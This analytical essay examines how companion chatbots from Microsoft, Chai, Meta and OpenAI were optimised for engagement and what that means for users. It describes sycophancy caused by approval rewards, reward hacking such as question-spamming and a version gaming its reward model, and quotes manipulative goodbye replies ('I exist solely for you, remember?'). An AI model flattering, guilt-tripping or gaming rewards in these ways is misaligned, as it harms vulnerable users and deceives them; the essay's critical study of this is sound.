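*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which features of companions might cause harm. It links causes, such as commercial incentives or training for engagement, to traits of the companion, and those traits to harms such as lost autonomy or weaker friendships. It presents these links as speculative hypotheses for others to test, some of them drawn from science fiction.

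A relationship with an AI companion has no natural endpoint, whereas people move away, marry, quarrel or die. A company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to add an ending. Some Replika users feel guilty about leaving. One wrote on Reddit that he knew his companion was a program, but worried about what would happen to her if he could no longer talk to her. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could write better endings, and mention that some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home.

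Users may also feel protective towards a companion that seems vulnerable. In one experiment, people were more likely to leave a small humanoid robot on when it objected fearfully to being switched off, and many of them gave compassion as a reason. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that this response gives apps that earn money from engagement an incentive to make users feel needed. It also predicts that a companion's displays of distress will keep users talking for longer if researchers first strengthen users' attachment to it.

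The remaining two traits that Knox and colleagues examine in detail are jealous, clinging behaviour and the risk that a company will withdraw the product. Engagement does not fully explain either trait, because companies often withdraw products that bring in too little money, and some users choose possessive characters for themselves. Knox and colleagues describe such choices in terms of first-order and second-order agency. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit serves the first-order desire to smoke but frustrates the second-order desire to quit.

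By their broad definition, a companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, a companion could harm a housebound widower even though it made his life better, because a more responsibly designed one would have helped him more. That standard is sensible for a designer, but it can't show that people would be better off if companions did not exist.

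### Do loyal customers show that a product is good for them?

Defenders of the industry can reply that a company needs its customers to come back, and that people don't keep coming back to something that makes them miserable. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its model of recommendation systems, users drift away if the recommendations are poor, but they also lose interest if they consume too much. A company that wants engagement to last therefore has a reason to suggest breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues also think that the number of people who return is more informative than the length of their visits. If visits get longer while fewer people return, the product probably appeals more to impulse than to what people want on reflection.

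Retention is a better guide to welfare than session length, but it tracks welfare only when users notice what the product is doing to them and can leave easily. Someone who loses an hour's sleep to a companion will blame it the next morning, but someone who slowly loses a friendship because of it may not. Leaving isn't easy for users who feel guilty about it or who have come to want the companion more than they like it.

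The user's alternatives must also stay as good as they were, because net gain rises when they get worse. The user with *p* = 0.8 gets nothing from the app that she couldn't get elsewhere. If her friends stop calling because she is always busy, and *W*, the value of her alternatives, falls from 1 to 0.5, her net gain from the app rises from 0 to 3. The app is no better, but she now has a stronger reason to open it because the rest of her life is worse, and the company would see her as a more loyal customer.

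According to Denton and colleagues, recommendation platforms that moved from counting clicks to long-term measures such as retention often failed to reduce problems like addiction and weaker relationships, and sometimes made them worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use was correlated with slightly lower wellbeing later, though this doesn't show that the use caused it.

Retention can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who has just moved to a new city might talk to a companion every night for two months, grow more confident, join a climbing club and delete the app. In the company's retention figures, they would look the same as a user who deleted it in disgust.

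## How companion chatbots were trained to keep people talking

Microsoft, Chai Research and Meta have published engineering papers on chatbots they built for companionship or entertainment. The papers explain what each developer tried to increase and how. The companies are describing their own products, but some of the results count against the metrics they chose.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

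In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe Microsoft's chatbot as an AI companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. They measured its success mainly by conversation turns per session, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. The average rose from 5 at the launch in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and stayed there. In their own user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

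The team treated a chat as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects what happens next. At every turn, the system uses the state of the conversation to choose a reply or a skill, such as telling a story or recommending a song. The user's response supplies the reward, and the best strategy is the one with the highest expected number of turns. A joke that gets only a short answer can still be the right choice if it leads to ten more turns about comedy. In practice, the team used this model more to guide the design than to train the system. They wrote many of the skills by hand, improved the rest by A/B testing, and left training the whole system on a single objective for future work.

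For ordinary chat, XiaoIce gathered candidate replies, mostly from its own past conversations, and a ranking model scored them. The model was trained on examples that people had graded 0 if the reply was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it was likely to keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive the conversation forward. For a user with a stomach ache, a remark that exercise is healthy got 0, a question about drinking hot water got 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got 2. The scale combined kindness and prolonging the conversation in a single score, so the model could not learn to distinguish them.

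Another component changed the subject when the user began sending dull messages such as "OK" or "go on". In a one-month test, it added half a turn to the average conversation. In one sample conversation, a man says he is going to bed. XiaoIce replies that it will see its favourite singer in its dreams, and he stays for a song and an offer to remind him about concert tickets.

XiaoIce's empathy module, which Microsoft released in July 2018, first rewrites the user's message to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with a singer's name. It then labels the topic and the user's intention, mood and opinion, and adds a profile with details such as age, interests and occupation. Finally, it sets target labels for a reply that should suit the user's mood and XiaoIce's persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. In a test on the Chinese social network Weibo, the module made no significant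 difference to turns per session, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues give no growth figure for similar users without the module, so publicity may explain some of the rise. The module may also have attracted or kept users without increasing turns per session.

The longest text conversation Zhou and colleagues found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. They checked that the user was not another bot, but more than one person may have been typing. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper about the same chatbot, treats such sessions as evidence of its value to users in their daily lives. Zhou and colleagues are more cautious, warning that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction. They suggest that it could tell users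 to go to bed if they start a long conversation at 2 a.m. They also mention a 30-minute limit on sessions, to force users to take breaks, but don't explain how a 29-hour session is consistent with that limit.

### Zo and the trouble with long sessions

A conversation can also be long because it is going badly. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), which assesses chatbots on Amazon's Alexa, notes that users may need extra turns to correct a misunderstanding, though a sample of conversations suggested that this had little effect on the totals. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bot can lengthen a chat by repeatedly asking what the user means, but few people will then want to talk to it again. They averaged turns over one to six months to make this tactic less likely to work.

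Microsoft's Zo, a North American counterpart to XiaoIce that ran from 2016 to 2019, provides some evidence on whether long conversations bring people back. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 users. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than others, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. They ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if these reduce engagement overall, but say they cannot answer the question from correlations.

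Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. Someone who talked to Zo only once, for three hours, has a very high average, which someone with 50 sessions could match only if dozens of them were long. Zo's poor memory could also be responsible, since people who had confided in it found the next day that it remembered nothing.

Engagement also varied with users' motives, which judges sorted by reading the logs for what each user seemed to want. People who used Zo mainly for games and other set skills averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges each. Those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges, so for them long sessions and frequent visits went together. Those who wanted a friend came back most often, averaging 12.2 sessions, and many of them seemed to be vulnerable young people who complained of rejection or bullying. Some reacted very badly when Zo was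 unkind.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues at MIT and Google (2020) tried to reward something closer to enjoyment, using signs in the conversation itself such as laughter and positive sentiment. Chatbots could game these rewards too. When asking questions earned a reward, a chatbot trained purely to maximise it asked nothing but questions. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the chatbot for straying too far from the language of a model trained on ordinary conversation.

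### Chai's metrics and automatic labels

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to make the chatbots on Chai's app more engaging without paying people to grade replies. Three of their metrics matter most here:

- Mean conversation length is the total number of messages users send, divided by the number of conversations. Three conversations with 4, 6 and 20 user messages have a mean length of 10.
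- Retry rate is the number of chatbot replies that users asked the app to regenerate at least once, divided by all its replies.
- Day-30 retention is counted from each user's first conversation.

Irvine and colleagues write that companies often ultimately want to optimise retention. Because retention takes a month to measure, the researchers used conversation length for quick tests, most of which lasted 12 hours.

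Irvine and colleagues left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their average, because a few very long ones can distort it. Of 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but about 530 had more than 5,000. The cutoff is statistically sensible, but the metric would not have changed if a new version had pushed heavy users from 500 messages to 5,000. Chai also limited free users to 70 messages a day, which gave anyone who wanted longer conversations a reason to pay.

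Chai needed many replies labelled as good or bad to train a reward model, and it based the labels on what users did next. The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise. The last *K* replies of every conversation therefore count as unengaging. The no-retry label is 1 unless the user asked for a different reply. A combined label is 1 only if both other labels are 1.

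Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her manager, in an invented conversation of five turns, and *K* is 2:

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Later messages from her | Did she retry? | Continuation | No retry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what happened | 4 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Takes the manager's side | 3 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Asks what she wishes she had said | 2 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
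| 4 | Suggests that she ring her sister | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Wishes her luck with the call | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth reply may have been the most useful, but the continuation label marks it as a failure because she stopped chatting to follow its advice. Accidental errors, such as when a user leaves because their train has arrived, mostly cancel out over millions of conversations. This kind of error does not, because advice that sends people off to do something else tends to come near the end of conversations.

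The same process might also favor romantic replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs it analyses, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Perhaps people who are already attached both talk longer and attract more romantic messages. A reward model trained to predict whether the user will continue could still learn the association, whatever its cause.

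### Choosing one reply from four

Chai's reward model was a small language model that read the latest part of the conversation and a possible reply, then estimated the probability that the reply would be labeled 1. The chatbot, a larger model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, wrote candidate replies, normally four, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-*N* sampling.

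Suppose that the woman now writes that it is getting late. The chatbot produces four candidates, and the reward model scores them (again, the numbers are made up):

- a wish for a good night's sleep, 0.21
- advice to deal with the manager in the morning, 0.34
- a claim to have been thinking about her all day, 0.66
- a question about whether the manager has done this before, 0.78

The app sends the question. Nobody has told the chatbot to keep her awake, and the model that wrote the four candidates has not changed. Selecting among its replies is enough to make the conversation harder to end.

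The method improved with scale. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and a reward model ten times the size added about 5. An app with many users has an advantage because those users' conversations are the training data. Users' explicit ratings were much less useful. Chai asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

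### Longer conversations or more loyal users

Irvine and colleagues then compared the labels in a live test. For 30 days, separate groups of new users talked to different versions of a chatbot. One version had no reward model, and the others had a reward model trained on the continuation label, the no-retry label or both. The table shows the changes relative to the version with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
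|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users whose chatbot had no reward model were still active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring the share to about 13%.

Training on continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, 12.1%. Training on retries barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%, and the third version raised it by 30.3%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two is probably real, while the difference between the second and third could be chance. All three versions increased both conversation length and retention, but a company that chose among them by conversation length would have picked the worst one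 for retention.

The model trained on continuation reduced retries slightly more than the one trained to avoid them, so the retry rates don't support the explanation that users came back because avoiding retries made them more satisfied. Irvine and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two models' results, but it fits the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that return visits are more informative than the length of a visit. The abstract of Chai's paper obscures this point with the claim that a 70% rise in conversation length "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. In the test that produced the 30.3% rise, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

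Irvine and colleagues report no wellbeing outcomes and did not ask users about loneliness, mood, sleep or friends. They assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often. The paper is unfinished in places, with an X where a number should be, but the results in the table are complete.

### Later work at Chai and Meta

Chai next combined three fairly small models, picking one at random to write each reply (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). Each model saw the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, and so partly adopted their style. In a 30-day test on the Chai app, the mixture beat each of the three models and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent. The comparison with GPT-3.5 was probably unfair, because Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used the 2023 reward model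 to select their replies, and the paper does not mention doing either for GPT-3.5.

Lu and colleagues call engagement their "main objective function" and measure it as average time spent per visiting user. They write that retention may not match what is "of true interest", and that good conversations are likely to keep users captivated for longer. The choice is surprising because Chai's own test had shown shortly before that the label producing the longest conversations did the least for retention.

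The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, which lets users create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth measures how regularly users engage during a test week. Depth is the average total engagement that week among users who engaged at all.

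Chai's 2023 method only selected among replies, whereas Meta's also changed the model that writes them. Each round worked roughly as follows:

1. Meta collected recent conversations from the current version and filtered them for safety and privacy.
2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. Other models learned to predict what users would do, such as giving a thumbs-up (developers of general-purpose chatbots collect similar feedback) or continuing the conversation within 10 minutes.
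4. Meta trained the chatbot on high-scoring replies, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes new replies and shifts towards those that score well.
5. Meta compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test.

Meta's reward came mainly from annotators' preferences. Meta used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation only to select training examples, because data on user behaviour proved noisy. It therefore relied less directly on continuation than Chai had, though it asked annotators to judge how engaging a reply was rather than whether it benefited the user.

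Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user conversations had rated version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. The chatbot had learned to produce replies that resembled the engaging ones in the reward model's training data but did not engage real users. Its emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

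This safeguard keeps a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but it does not protect users who are harmed by their own engagement. A version that kept people up at night would pass. Meta did check for other faults, including unsafe replies, preachy replies and characters that ignored their creators' instructions, and the last of these became much rarer. Nie and colleagues give wellbeing as one of the product's purposes but do not list it among their measures of progress. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people stay for a month, let alone whether they are better off.

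### What is known of current practice

Chai's papers describe its methods up to January 2024, and Meta's tests ended in April 2025, so either company may have changed its targets since. Nie and colleagues, who name Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika as popular products, call the development of conversational models "largely opaque". More is known about how companion apps make money. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which examined how apps including Chai respond when users say goodbye, lists subscriptions, purchases and advertising as their main sources of revenue.

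Outside researchers have started to study how chatbots were trained by working backwards from their replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to transcripts from companion apps. This method finds the reward that would best explain the chatbots' replies to vulnerable users, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The results could show that an app consistently favours agreement over advice to seek help, even if the company publishes nothing. But they cannot identify the company's actual training target, because an app trained for retention and one trained on users' ratings might both learn to agree.

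## What companies' own statements and records say about engagement

Public statements, leaked documents and court exhibits can sometimes show that a company aimed to increase engagement, which transcripts cannot show. These sources need careful reading, because a company can profit from long conversations without having tried to lengthen them. It may have trained its chatbot to please people and got longer conversations as a side effect. The best evidence that a company set out to increase use is a written goal, or a decision by managers to choose the more engaging version despite a warning.

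### How the products earn money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, but many are free to try. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, a US consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules on these products, cites estimates from the market research firm Appfigures. At least 337 companion products were earning money in 2025. People downloaded them 118 million times in 2024, and Appfigures expected them to earn just over $120 million in 2025. The two totals cover different years, but they suggest that most people who try these apps pay little or nothing, and that the income comes from a minority.

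Some of these customers are paying for intimacy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its animated companions as a feature for paying subscribers. One of them, Ani, opened by telling the user to sit, relax and take her hands. Both companies stand to gain if users become attached, but that incentive doesn't show that either company trained its characters to create attachment.

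Replika knew that many of its most active users were vulnerable. Claypool cites a Harvard case study in which the company's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. Kuyda, the founder, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". The company kept serving these users without presenting itself as a mental health service.

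The most quoted figure for Character.AI is time spent, which Claypool puts at an average of up to 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than TikTok. This measures users' behavior, not the company's intentions. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, was open about the market he saw, saying on a podcast that there are "billions of lonely people out here" and calling this "a very, very cool problem". Character.AI has told Reuters that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people and that it has put safeguards on their conversations with children. That statement addresses the charge that the company deceives users, but not the concern about how much time they spend on the product.

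### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published much more about how one of its chatbots went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI first trains its model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been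 keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not disclosed the weights of the signals, but a hypothetical example shows how changing them can have this effect. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's bar. One possible reply is candid about the risks, and another tells him he has a gift for business.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
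|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Switching from the lower weight to the higher one makes training favour flattery over candour, even though the scores are the same and nobody at the company has asked for flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and several testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision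 as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that, as well as flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

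According to OpenAI, this was mainly a side effect of training on approval. The company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", an error that Denton and colleagues call alignment myopia. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, but it doesn't show whether they will stay longer or come back. However, OpenAI says it also looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, so engagement could have influenced which version it released.

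### OpenAI's targets for use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their report suggests that engagement did influence the choice. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update. The one it released, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. Managers released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and flattered users excessively.

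So the flattery seems to have been an accident of training, but OpenAI chose to release HH, and a measure of engagement counted in favour of doing so. In its own accounts, OpenAI mentions only "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". None of this shows that managers wanted a flattering model, since they may have thought that people were coming back because the model had improved. The version that OpenAI restored also had faults, since the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

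OpenAI did not always pay much attention to engagement measures. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

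In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that "our goal isn't to hold your attention" and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, gave The New York Times the same reason for tracking returns, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Frequent returns are compatible with less time spent, since a student who asks one question each morning and closes the app returns every day but spends very little time there. But the return rate, like any engagement metric, can't distinguish help from dependence.

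On the same day, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. It shows a message asking whether this is a good time to stop, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Safety researchers at OpenAI had thought of this months earlier, after a study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, so OpenAI didn't act on the idea until reports of serious harm appeared, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The reminders are some evidence that OpenAI is not trying to maximise minutes, but weaker evidence that it is not trying to maximise return visits, which breaks may increase. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many people take the break.

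The clearest sign that OpenAI intended to increase use came in October 2025. The company had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more readily, and some users had complained that it was cold. Turley then declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history, according to four employees who could read the message. He also said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

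OpenAI could have met its target for daily users without increasing users' dependence on ChatGPT, for example by signing up new people or making it better at spreadsheets. But Turley raised the problem of connecting with users in the same announcement, and that month Altman said that ChatGPT could become more of a friend again because the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company also had a goal for weekly users, judging by The Information's headline *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

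### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States, while more expensive subscriptions would carry none. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the company's firmest commitment on engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company also promised that adverts would not influence answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. During the test, it would not show adverts to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or near topics such as health, mental health or politics. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) expected OpenAI to keep some of these promises in the short term, but thought the one about time spent would be harder to keep.

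The advertising business grew quickly, and by the end of August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, adverts ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Even so, $1 billion spread over more than a billion weekly users is about $1 per person per year, while an American who subscribes to Go pays $96. The figure per person who sees adverts must be higher, since many users see none, but a subscriber still brings in far more. OpenAI is also under pressure to sell more adverts, because in April it had expected them to bring in $2.5 billion in 2026, according to The Daily Upside.

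How much adverts reward long conversations depends on what advertisers pay for. In most ChatGPT campaigns, they now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. A two-minute conversation comparing running shoes is therefore worth more than a two-hour conversation about a divorce, especially if OpenAI keeps adverts out of the second one. This gives the company less reason to prolong emotional conversations than a video app has to prolong scrolling. OpenAI may still benefit indirectly, because someone who talks about a divorce one day may ask about shoes the next. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it can also choose adverts using context from outside the current conversation. Its August announcement leaves open whether this includes conversations about personal troubles.

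OpenAI has described its limits on adverts in slightly different ways. In January it said that adverts "are not eligible to appear near" mental health and other sensitive topics. In October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it said that its safeguards assess each conversation and help to keep adverts out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. The October wording allows for some mistakes. Sensitive conversations are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. WeightWatchers advertises in ChatGPT, and a conversation about recipes can easily become one about hating your body.

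The August announcement repeats the promises about answers and private conversations but leaves out the one about time. It also says that the company's advertising principles still guide it, so the omission is not a retraction. Outsiders can't check the promise about time without seeing what OpenAI rewards in training and how it chooses between versions. OpenAI (2026) reported that, in early tests, adverts had no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and few people dismissed them. Those results show that users put up with adverts but don't rule out overuse, since people can overuse a product they trust.

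OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents" in September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. An advertiser might well want that conversation to be long and friendly. Like the rest of ChatGPT's advertising, this is so far evidence of an incentive to keep people talking, not of an attempt to do so.

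### Meta's messages, rules and court exhibits

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and in October 2025 it tied people's conversations with its AI to that business. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reports an expert's prediction that Meta would next design bots to keep people talking. By then, Meta's engineers had spent more than a year training characters for engagement. Nie and colleagues later described this work in a paper, which shows that Meta intended to increase engagement. The other documents mostly show what the company was prepared to do or allow.

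One of Meta's methods was to have chatbots message users first. Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that worked on the project and knew it as "Project Omni". According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said that the follow-up messages would "provide value for users" and help to "improve re-engagement and user retention". For example, a character that had helped someone prepare for a job interview might write two days later to ask how the interview went.

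Meta put in writing that it intended to bring users back, though it set limits. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would send no more. A Meta spokesperson said that the feature would let people continue to explore topics of interest and have "more meaningful conversations". The limits protect people who have lost interest but do little for someone who is lonely and answers every time.

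Meta's internal rules for chatbots are more disturbing, but they are weaker evidence about engagement. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes a document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what chatbots could say. The document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and it did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or suggesting meeting in person. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed the document was authentic. He said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults.

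Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for launching companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Alison Lee, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said that the best way for companies across the industry to sustain use is to prey on people's "deepest desires to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed".

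More internal documents became public in January 2026 as exhibits in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. They indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In one exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg had rejected the idea.

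Stone replied that Reuters' own evidence contradicted its headline because, according to one document, Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with young people. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) reproduces the reply. Stone has a point about the headline, but a company can block explicit conversations while allowing romantic ones and refusing parental controls.

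Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that became public, so the exhibits contain only his colleagues' accounts of his views. Storyboard18 reported that, according to a February 2024 summary, he wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed and a framework based on "choice and non-censorship". That argument is about users' freedom. It fits the complaint about boring chatbots, and looser rules may well have increased use, but the summary does not give engagement as his reason. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the case, according to Fortune (2026). The lawsuit was about child safety across Meta's platforms, so the verdict doesn't settle why the company wanted its companions less restricted.

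## Audits of companion apps and experiments on goodbye messages

Company documents record what managers said they wanted, but anyone with a phone can check how a companion app behaves. One of the best-known checks tested what happens when a user tries to leave.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye before leaving a chat, which gives an app a chance to keep them there. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors first searched chat logs for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Such phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a web chatbot dating from 2008, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer sets of logs. The share rose above half in very long conversations.

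The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract speaks of "real farewells". GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and kept the app's next reply. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
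- a curiosity hook, which hints at something worth staying for ("before you go, I want to say one more thing")
- implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?")
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- physical restraint, as when a character grabs the user by the arm

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

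A third of the manipulative replies were mild ones like "You're leaving already?", which many hosts say to departing guests. Even without these, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative. A bigger problem is that the researchers picked popular characters at random from the screen on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will behave like one, so the rates partly reflect which characters people like.

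The rates also cover only replies to goodbyes. If users of these apps say goodbye about as often as the people in the logs, roughly 4 to 9 in 100 conversations would include a manipulative reply. Heavy users would see more of these replies because they have more and longer conversations.

### Do the tactics keep people talking?

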